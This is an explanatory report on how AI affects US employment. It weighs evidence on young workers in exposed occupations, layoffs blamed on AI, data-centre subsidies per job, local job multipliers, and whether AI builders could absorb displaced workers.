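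The Economist's estimate of 320,000 extra jobs in the industries that build and equip data centres is almost twice as large. Part of the gap could be workers who moved from other jobs, but the methods differ so much that it may also reflect errors in either. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how the Federal Reserve responds, and Furman calls it "just one model".

### Subsidies per job

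At least 35 states offer tax breaks to data centres, according to Bahar and Wright. Virginia's sales-tax exemption alone cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

The cost per job depends heavily on which estimate of the job gain is right. If a county gave its data centres $100 million in tax breaks, each job would cost about $23,000 if they brought 4,400 jobs, as the May estimate implied, but between $500,000 and $1 million if they brought 100 to 200.

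Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, put the cost in Illinois higher still, at about $1.4 million per data-centre job, based on 339 jobs and $5.4 billion of investment. *Plan of Record*, a study outline from the American Institute for Economic Research, lists this figure beside the economist Timothy Bartik's estimate that business tax incentives typically cost about $200,000 for each job they actually create.

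The two figures are not directly comparable, and correcting for the difference makes the Illinois subsidies look worse. The Illinois figure counts every job at the subsidised sites, including those that would have come anyway. Bartik's central estimate is that incentives of all kinds change only about 12 percent of companies' location decisions. If that held in Illinois, the subsidies would have cost about $12 million for each job they created.

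The share may be even lower for hyperscale sites, where tax breaks equal about 2 percent of construction spending and companies choose locations mainly for power, land and fibre. Tax breaks equal 62 percent of investment at colocation sites, so they may influence more decisions there, but Bahar and Wright found that those sites bring fewer jobs.

Hicks concludes that job creation can't justify the subsidies. Tax revenue is a stronger reason to attract data centres, because it can fund schools and other local services that employ people. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher quoted by Skinner, considers tax revenue a larger benefit to towns than jobs, provided the towns haven't given it away in tax breaks.

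## What has happened to jobs in the industries that use AI?

The industries that use AI have not lost large numbers of jobs to it so far, but they are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused. Since 2023 some office occupations have shrunk noticeably, while others that seemed just as vulnerable have grown.

### How early the evidence is

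In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share of businesses is lower partly because most businesses are small and each counts once, whatever its size. Some employees also use AI tools that their employer has not approved.

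Studies of employment up to mid-2026 also measure the effects of much weaker AI than firms can now buy. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) reports that the best agent did so on about 4 percent of projects in March 2026. Anthropic reported 41 percent for its newest model in November.

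### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same group of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The economists ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up. A task counts in full if the model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. If the model could halve the time for three of them by itself and for four more with extra software, the occupation scores 0.5. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

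| Group of workers | Change in jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6 percent |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4 percent |
| Aged 22–25, in the three less exposed fifths | +10 percent |
| Aged 22–25, in the two most exposed fifths | −11 percent |
| Aged 35–49, in the two most exposed fifths | +10 percent |

In June 2026, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was at 89 percent of its 2022 level, compared with 110 percent in the other occupations. It was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, a gap that had widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

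A gap of this size barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022, so the missing jobs are at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample.

Firms reduced these jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

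Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where it mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in automation, but had no clear link with helping uses. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more helping uses were associated with slightly higher employment. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern is some of the better evidence that AI played a part.

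The gap is only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded, so most of it arose in the industries that use AI. But the sample contains few firms with under ten employees and may miss start-ups that are hiring.

Many of the young people who miss out on these jobs seem to find other work. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were at first 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 percent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Such moves could explain why youth unemployment, according to The Economist, was close to its lowest in decades relative to the overall rate.

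### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that their figures measure AI's effect. Other things changed around the time ChatGPT appeared, and occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways.

The biggest difficulty is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. In the economists' main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the difference to 9 points, which could more plausibly be due to chance. However, AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, so this comparison may also remove part of AI's real effect.

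The pandemic is a weaker explanation. Exposed occupations, which often allow people to work from home, did unusually well in 2020 and then lost ground. Their advantage for young workers rose by about 13 points and later fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall could be a return to normal, but the other 17 took them below their 2018 and 2019 position.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation for the result. One alternative is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate hardly changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

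Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make firms reluctant to hire people who need training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online career profiles and job advertisements, in which remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. In the ADP data, accounting for remote work reduces the link only slightly. The two data sets may cover different firms.

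National surveys also show a much smaller gap. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it fell by 2 percent, which could be due to chance. The survey data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap has since widened nationally as it has at ADP's clients.

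Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether similar gaps had appeared before generative AI existed. They used employer records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in industries with more and less exposed jobs. By the end of 2025, young people's employment in the more exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent relative to these other groups. By the same calculation, the relative fall was 15 percent in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent in the 2008–09 recession, when AI can't have been the cause.

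In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment held steady. The recent gap is also larger than most of those that Meng and Chen found outside recessions, and it arose while unemployment was near 4 percent. But when they labeled industries as exposed at random within each broad sector, they got a gap at least as large about 12 percent of the time.

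Young people's access to jobs exposed to AI seems to have fallen, but the size of the fall nationally is uncertain. AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but the evidence is too weak to say how much.

### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not should be more informative than comparing occupations by exposure scores, which do not measure use. Studies of adoption have produced conflicting results. According to Meng and Chen's review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms hired fewer junior staff after adopting AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no decline among early-career workers that they could link to adoption. Baird and colleagues (2026) found that firms that adopted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

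Part of the conflict may come from how AI's abilities are spread across a job. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that firms need fewer people in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average, but that the loss is smaller when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few tasks. For example, AI might be able to do a fifth of the work in each of two jobs. If that fifth is all of the report-writing, the worker can spend the freed time on clients. If it is a fifth of every task, the worker has no separate task to move to, and the firm may need four people instead of five.

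Labour law may matter too. Meng and Chen report that firms in France hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in jobs highly exposed to AI, but also ended fewer of those contracts. In California, by contrast, a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

As with robots, firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from their rivals. Firms that were already growing or cutting costs may also be the most likely to adopt it.

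Firms may also have slowed pay growth instead of cutting jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for Apollo, an investment firm. In occupations where people use Claude heavily, they found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. The employment result covers workers of all ages, so it could easily miss a decline among the youngest. The wage result is less convincing because the estimated decline was 24 percent among service workers but undetectable among top earners, who might be expected to use AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations.

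### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 214,218 cuts between 2023 and November 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The Economist's rounded figure of 200,000 comes from the same count. Two-thirds of the cuts came in 2026.

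| Period in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,900 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |
| January to November | 142,393 | 12,900 |

The Economist's often-repeated average of 16,000 job cuts a month covers the first part of the year. Even at that rate, the cuts equaled about 1 percent of the 1.7 million workers American employers let go in a typical month.

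These figures are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated. They are based on the reasons employers give for job cuts, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, and nobody checks whether AI can do the work of the people who leave. A company may tell investors that it is automating rather than admit that its sales are weak. Another may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity.

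The total number of announced cuts suggests that some employers are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier, while cuts blamed on AI rose by 160 percent. Much of the drop came from government, which had made unusually deep cuts in 2025. Outside government, announced cuts still fell by roughly 23 percent. If AI were causing many additional layoffs, layoffs for other reasons must have fallen by even more.

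Announced cuts are also plans, and some take years to carry out. In November Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan may therefore account for much of the November jump. Some of those jobs may disappear as people retire.

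Technology companies, which include many of AI's makers, announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, more than any other industry. In November, however, the employers that cited AI as a reason for cuts included some outside the technology industry, such as consumer-goods companies and insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record, though not all of these were because of AI.

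Total employment shows little sign of a surge in layoffs. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the 90,000 that forecasters expected, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but unemployment fell to 4 percent. One month's figures are too noisy to show a change in trend.

### The shortfall in white-collar jobs

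The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former Commerce Secretary, helped to found. It compares the number of these jobs in 2026 with the number there would be if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. The trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is 31.9 million. The shortfall includes people whom firms never hired, and is seven times the number of layoffs blamed on AI.

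Less than half of the gap is a fall in employment. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar jobs have declined by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The remaining 800,000 jobs in the gap are ones that would have been added if the earlier growth had continued.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the old trend after 2019 even without AI, the expected total for 2026 would be about 700,000 lower and the gap would shrink by almost half. Slower growth of the working-age population or a shift of office work abroad could cause such a slowdown.

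The timing also suggests causes besides AI. Employment in finance, insurance, information and business services began to fall in late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). Few firms can have reorganised their offices around ChatGPT by then, as it had just come out. The institute attributes the fall to companies correcting their pandemic hiring spree, streamlining their operations, and automating work, including with AI.

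Overhiring can explain why employment fell, but undoing it should have returned employment to its earlier trend, not left it 1.5 million below. If that trend is a fair guide, something else must explain the gap, and AI is a more likely cause for the later years than for the start.

The gap in entry-level jobs fits the payroll data better. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the whole economy.

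### Occupations that grew and occupations that shrank

Some occupations that AI seemed to threaten have gained jobs. The Economist reports that employment grew by about 11 percent among paralegals and 6 percent among market-research analysts between 2023 and 2025, compared with a national average of around 2.5 percent. But since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10 percent among customer-service workers and 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants. Customer service and secretarial work are much larger occupations, so more jobs were lost than gained.

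Lower prices could explain the gains if clients responded by buying much more. Suppose AI allowed each paralegal to do 20 percent more work. With 11 percent more paralegals, the amount of work would have risen by a third. By Bessen's formula, that requires a demand elasticity of about 1.6. Demand for legal work could be that elastic, because many people and small firms with legal problems can't afford help at present prices.

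But the employment figures can't show that this happened. To test it, economists would need to know whether the price of legal work fell and how much more of it clients bought. Without that data, other explanations fit the gains equally well. Law firms may be giving paralegals who use AI the work that junior lawyers used to do, in which case paralegals are gaining jobs that lawyers are losing. Lawsuits and mergers may have increased for reasons unrelated to AI. Surveys also measure employment imprecisely in occupations as small as this one.

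The job losses are easier to understand. Customers don't call a help desk more often when calls become cheaper to answer, so if AI can handle half the calls, the company needs fewer people. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one person to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but the shop has no more customers than before, so it needs three fewer people.

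Some of the decline would have happened without generative AI. Email, online calendars and word processors had been reducing the need for secretaries for decades, and customer-service work can also move abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,000 jobs by 2035.

Across white-collar industries as a whole, demand has not yet grown enough to make up for the labour that firms have saved. Employment in finance, information and business services has fallen even though output has kept growing. Hiring in professional and business services is about 10 percent below its 2015–19 average. Employment in these industries could still recover if AI makes their services much cheaper, but so far job gains are limited to particular occupations.

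## Do the new jobs reach the people and places that lost the old ones?

Jobs created by new technologies often don't reach the people who lost work. They tend to start in a few rich cities, usually require a degree, and take decades to spread, while the technology can remove jobs anywhere. Each new high-tech job also creates service jobs in the same city, but probably only one or two, and many of those go to people who move there.

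Suppose insurers across the United States cut 1,000 clerks and a chip plant in Arizona hires 1,000 people. The total number of jobs stays the same, but the plant may open three years after the clerks lose their jobs, it needs technicians and engineers, and few of the clerks live in Arizona. The clerks could still gain indirectly. If the plant hires a technician from a hospital, the hospital has a vacancy, and whoever fills it leaves another one. A clerk may eventually get one of these jobs, but only if the clerk lives near it and can do the work.

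### How technology jobs spread

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, measured how fast such jobs spread across the United States. They searched patents for phrases that came into use after 1970, such as "cloud computing", and kept those that Wikipedia describes as technologies, which gave them 1,286 technologies. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one.

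A technology's pioneer locations are the cities where inventors filed most of its early patents. For the technologies that company executives discussed most, 56 percent of the pioneer locations were in Silicon Valley or in the big north-eastern cities from Boston to Washington. Jobs involving a technology started in the same places and then spread slowly. The estimates imply that these jobs would take 54 or 82 years, depending on the method, to spread evenly across the country.

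Pioneer cities kept their advantage longer in skilled jobs, for about 45 years in occupations where most people have degrees, compared with 31 years in occupations where few do. Jobs using a technology also spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs developing or producing it. The pioneer cities' advantage in development and production showed no clear sign of fading.

In the year a technology took off, about 57 percent of the job postings that mentioned it required a degree. Thirty years later, about 50 percent of the postings that mentioned it still did. By comparison, 30 percent of Americans had a degree in 2015.

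The exact numbers of years are uncertain because the data cover only about the first 30 years of a technology. The method also correctly sorted jobs into those making a technology and those using it only about two-thirds of the time. Random sorting errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference may be larger.

The study does not show that using a technology creates jobs. It counts an advertisement for someone to sell cinema tickets on a tablet as a technology job, although cinemas sold tickets before tablets existed. Kalyani and colleagues also note that their data leave out the jobs that technologies destroyed. The finding about jobs making the technology is more useful here, since few of those jobs would exist without the technology, and they stay close to where it began.

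### Makers in other countries

Many of the jobs making new technologies are also abroad. TSMC has most of its chip plants in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make much of the memory that AI systems use. Many of the largest robot makers are Japanese or European. A country that imports chips and robots can lose jobs in the industries that use them while gaining almost none from making them.

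Hunt and Hunt forecast 32 new jobs for every 100 that robots displaced, assuming that the United States would build as many robots as it bought. If it had imported them all, only 15 of the 32, those in engineering and maintenance, would have been American.

The United States has most of the leading AI laboratories but imports much of the hardware. Most other countries import both the AI systems and the hardware, so any jobs they gain from AI must come mainly from the industries that use it.

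### Moretti's five local jobs

Cities compete for technology companies partly because these companies bring other jobs with them, as their engineers eat in restaurants, visit dentists and hire builders. A new job's local multiplier is the number of additional jobs it brings to the same area.

The best-known estimate comes from Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that each new high-tech job in a metropolitan area leads to five more outside high tech in the long run. Moretti, quoted by Brookings (2012), says two of the five are professional jobs, such as doctor or lawyer, and three are jobs such as waiter or shop assistant. He credited Apple's 12,000 employees in Cupertino with more than 60,000 other jobs in the area. That figure comes from multiplying Apple's staff by five, so it is not separate evidence for the estimate.

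*Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) describes how Moretti compared the growth of manufacturing and local services in American cities between 1980 and 2000. A well-run city may attract both factories and restaurants, so to isolate the effect of manufacturing, he predicted each city's manufacturing growth from its mix of industries at the start of each decade and the national growth of those industries. A 10 percent rise in manufacturing jobs led to 3.3 percent more service jobs. Cities had almost five service jobs for every manufacturing job, so each new manufacturing job created about 1.6 service jobs. The same method gave a higher figure, 4.9, for high-tech jobs, probably because they pay more.

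Later estimates are mostly smaller than Moretti's 1.6. Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*, reproduced that figure exactly from Moretti's files, then changed the method. Moretti's national growth figures included the city he was studying, so a large city's growth could influence its own prediction. Van Dijk left that city out, weighted the two decades equally, and counted services that cities sell elsewhere, such as finance, as traded industries. These changes cut the multiplier to 0.84.

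Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, found a different problem with Moretti's method. Suppose a new plant brings 1,000 jobs to a town, and the resulting higher wages and rents drive out 250 other manufacturing jobs. Manufacturing and services each grow by 750 jobs. Moretti's method compares these two gains and gives one extra job for each manufacturing job. But the plant's 1,000 jobs led to a total gain of only 1,500, or half an extra job for each job at the plant.

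They avoided this by measuring the effect on all local jobs, and they used more detailed industry data. The table shows the extra jobs per new job. Their published figures include the first job, so the table's figures are one lower.

| Estimate | Average job | High-tech job |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti and Thulin, US figures from Moretti's earlier work | 1.6 (manufacturing) | 4.9 |
| Moretti and Thulin, Sweden | 0.5 (traded industries) | 1 |
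| Bartik and Sotherland, United States | 0.3 to 0.8 (all industries) | 0.9 to 1, or nearly 2 where high tech is already strong |

In *Local job multipliers revisited* (2022), Osman and Kemeny also found about half an extra job for each new traded job in the United States and less than one for each new high-tech job. What Works Growth's *Local multipliers* (2019), a review of the evidence, gives averages of 0.9 extra jobs for each new traded job and 1.9 for each new technology job.

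Some newer evidence points to larger multipliers. *Local High-Tech Job Multipliers in Europe* reports that each worker in a high-skilled occupation creates up to five jobs in less skilled services in the same region, with the largest effects in southern Europe. That study counts skilled workers in general, so part of the difference from the smaller estimates may come from how each study defines high-tech. For each American high-tech job, one or two extra jobs is a better estimate than five.

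Even these jobs may do little for people who already live in the area. In a later paper, *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration*, van Dijk estimated that each new traded job in an American city attracts about one extra service job, but that workers from other regions fill most of them. The paper found no significant gain for existing residents. Growth in technology jobs also raises housing and other living costs in American cities, according to What Works Growth, so a displaced clerk who stays may pay higher rent without getting one of the new jobs.

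### Why local multipliers don't add up

Local multipliers, like the county studies of data centres, can include jobs that have only moved. If a waiter leaves Cleveland for a new restaurant in San Jose, the total gains of all the cities that attracted technology companies would include the waiter's job as new and leave out any loss in Cleveland.

Moretti and Thulin also point out that people can move to a growing city more easily than to a growing country, so a city can add service jobs without pushing up wages as much. They therefore treat the local multiplier for services as an upper limit on the national one. For suppliers, the local multiplier underestimates the national one, because many of a company's suppliers are in other cities and a local study misses them.

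### The claim that IT supports 19 percent of jobs

National counts that use multipliers have a related problem. Atkinson (2022), in *How the IT Sector Powers the U.S. Economy*, says that IT "enabled" 19 percent of American private-sector jobs in 2020. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, helped pay for this ITIF report, which is also the source of the count of 5.9 million IT workers. ITIF says it kept full editorial control.

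| Jobs in 2020 | Number | Share of private-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|
| In the IT sector | 5.9 million | 4 percent |
| At its suppliers | 10.7 million | 8 percent |
| From the spending of these workers | 8.7 million | 7 percent |
| Total | 25.3 million | 19 percent |

More than three-quarters of the jobs are therefore outside the IT sector, in businesses that serve IT companies or their workers. Using IT doesn't put a job in the total, so a bank clerk who works on a computer all day is counted only if the bank has such customers.

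Atkinson got the two middle rows by multiplying IT employment by an average of the multipliers that the Economic Policy Institute, another think tank, gives for IT industries. If that was a simple average, it gives small industries too much weight. Suppose 900,000 people work in computer services, where each job supports two others, and 100,000 make chips, where each job supports eight. Together they support 2.6 million other jobs. Multiplying all one million workers by five, the simple average of the two multipliers, would give 5 million.

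Atkinson also counts some people twice. Chip makers are in Atkinson's IT sector, so someone who makes chips for computers is one of the 5.9 million and can be counted again as a supplier to computer makers. The sector is defined broadly, and includes online shops and computer repair.

The larger problem is that every industry can make the same claim. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per 100 direct jobs, by major private-sector industry group*, 100 jobs in retailing support 122 others and 100 in durable manufacturing support 744. Even if every industry counted only 122 other jobs for every 100 of its own, as retailing does, the total would be 2.2 times the number of jobs that exist. Several industries would count the same dentist if her patients included programmers, car workers and teachers. Without the IT sector, most of its suppliers and their staff would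 have found other work, so the 19 percent is a poor measure of how many jobs would disappear.

### What displaced workers earn

People who lose long-held jobs usually find work again, but often for less money. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left shrinking firms in the 1980s. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than if they had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms, and depended partly on the state of the local labour market.

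These workers lost their jobs in a hard decade for Pennsylvania's industry, so office workers who lose theirs in a stronger economy may do better. The Pennsylvania figures also cover only people who lost long-held jobs, so they are of little use for judging what happens to the young people whom firms now hire less often because of AI.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which workers could cope best with losing their jobs. They scored 356 occupations on workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and on the number of jobs nearby (Brookings, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores.

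That is encouraging for programmers and lawyers, but 10.6 million workers are in exposed occupations with below-average scores. The scores describe occupations, not individuals. They predict how well people would cope, but not whether enough jobs will be open to them. If many people in the same occupation lose work at once, they will compete for the same vacancies.

### Could an office worker do the new jobs?

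Most jobs building AI require skills that a secretary or insurance clerk doesn't have. AI laboratories mainly hire researchers and software engineers. Chip designers need engineering degrees, and chip plants need technicians who can maintain complex machines and work shifts on site. Data-centre builders need electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years. A clerk who started an apprenticeship when construction of a large data-centre campus began might not qualify until after it was finished.

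IT jobs don't always require a degree. Atkinson found that 36 percent of IT workers had no college degree in 2019, and that they earned $53,023 on average, about 50 percent more than workers without degrees in other industries. But workers without degrees made up 65 percent of the workforce across all industries and only 18 percent at software publishers. The figures also cover only people IT companies had already hired, who may have learned to program without a degree, so they don't show what a clerk without those skills could earn there.

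For customer-service workers, the closest match is probably IT support, which has many of the vacancies at data centres. Someone who has spent years solving customers' problems by phone already has part of the skill and could learn the technical part fairly quickly. The e-commerce specialists who lost their jobs after 2000 found it easier to move, because nearby firms wanted the skills they already had. For most clerks, the nearest equivalent is office work at a hospital, school or local government, as long as those employers still need people to do it.

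## Could AI labs and chip makers absorb the workers AI displaces?

AI labs and chip makers could absorb some displaced workers, but probably not most of them if AI displaces much more than 1 percent of American workers. The companies that build AI and equip its data centres may add hundreds of thousands of jobs, but 1 percent of the country's roughly 160 million jobs is 1.6 million, and 5 percent is 8 million. At that scale, most people who lost work would need jobs in other industries, and AI may be able to do some of those jobs too.

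### The promise of jobs in building AI

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, is the best-known optimist. In August 2026, after Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to massive unemployment, Huang replied that with all the new chip plants, computer plants and data centres, "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak" (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Huang lists electricians, plumbers, steelworkers and network technicians among the workers data centres need, and points out that none of them needs a doctorate in computer science.

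"Hundreds of thousands" is plausible, and close to The Economist's estimate of 320,000 extra jobs in the industries that build and equip data centres. But at Davos in January 2026, Huang said that the largest economic benefit would come from companies that apply AI in fields such as finance, health care and manufacturing, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. His view that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates therefore depends mainly on the industries that use it.

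In a letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company's building plans for the next five years would require about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics (Lehane 2025). GBCA, a contractors' association, later reported the claim as OpenAI needing about 20 percent more skilled tradespeople than now exist. Only GBCA's version would require new people to enter the trades, since the workers in the letter could come from other building sites.

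President Trump told the British channel GB News that AI was already creating "millions and millions of jobs" and that "these are construction jobs", according to Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026).

An estimate of two million data-centre construction jobs is far too high. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 workers (Ma 2026, *The U.S. construction industry’s need for labor is soaring*). At that rate, the $105 billion a year being spent on data-centre construction in October 2026 would support about 360,000 jobs. Supporting two million would take about $580 billion a year.

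The America First Policy Institute accepts that the building jobs at each site are temporary, but argues that companies will keep starting new sites until at least 2030. It also cites a McKinsey estimate that each data-centre job leads to 3.5 others in the surrounding economy, which remain after the builders leave. The better studies find only one or two extra local jobs for each high-tech job. Even at McKinsey's rate, a campus with 300 permanent staff would bring only about 1,000 other jobs.

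### Forecasts of large job losses

Some leaders of AI companies expect job losses far too large for construction to offset. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reports that he was still warning about entry-level jobs in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reports that he argued in an essay published in June that a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly may inherently cause lasting job losses.

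U.S. unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. If it rose to 10 percent, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work, and if it rose to 20 percent, about 27 million more would be.

Economists at Amodei's company, Anthropic, have modelled a wider range of outcomes for the years to 2030, which readers can explore in *What will our economic future look like?* In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI's effect resembles that of the internet. In the middle one, AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. The most extreme has no historical precedent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In that scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent even though the economy grows very fast. The economists don't say how likely each scenario is.

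Huang sells the chips and Amodei sells the models, so neither is a neutral source. The evidence so far does not show losses on the scale Amodei predicted. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. But that finding describes mid-2026, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

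### How far the producing chain would have to grow

The table shows how large the industries that build AI would have to become to employ everyone AI displaced in addition to their present staff. The estimate of one million AI jobs includes people at companies that only use AI. Builders and suppliers, including software and computer services, account for roughly 600,000 of those jobs, so the table gives results for both figures. The last column shows how much employment in the rest of the economy would have to grow to absorb the same people.

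| Jobs displaced | Growth of a chain with 1 million jobs | Growth of a chain with 600,000 jobs | Growth needed in the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (1.6 million) | To 2.6 times its size | To 3.7 times | 1 percent |
| 5 percent (8 million) | To 9 times | To 14 times | 5 percent |
| 10 percent (16 million) | To 17 times | To 28 times | 11 percent |

An AI supply chain with 17 million workers would be larger than all of American manufacturing, which employs 12 to 13 million. Even growing from one million workers to 9 million in five years would require 55 percent growth every year. Anthropic has grown faster than that, but it had fewer than 1,000 staff at the end of 2024, and chip plants take years to build.

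The rest of the economy is so much larger that it could absorb 8 million people by adding about one job for every 19 it has now. But employers would need a reason to hire, such as more customers.

### What the spending could support

Another way to check the claims is to start with the money, the extra $500 billion or so that the United States now spends each year on data centres, their equipment and power. Suppose that 40 percent of this goes to American producers, that half of their share ends up as wages, including wages at their own suppliers, and that each worker costs $100,000 a year. The spending would then support one million jobs:

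*$500 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ $100,000 = 1 million*

All three of these figures are assumptions, and the result changes a lot with them.

| Share spent in the United States | Share of that going to wages | Cost per worker | Jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 60 percent | $80,000 | 1.9 million |
| 40 percent | 50 percent | $100,000 | 1 million |
| 25 percent | 50 percent | $100,000 | 625,000 |
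| 25 percent | 40 percent | $120,000 | 417,000 |

The last two rows are more realistic because Furman found that about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. These are also gross figures, because they include workers who would otherwise have had other jobs.

Even under the assumptions that give one million jobs, employing each million workers would take $500 billion of spending a year. Employing 8 million would take $4 trillion a year, and employing 16 million would take $8 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP. If only 25 percent of the money stayed in the country, employing 8 million would take $6.4 trillion.

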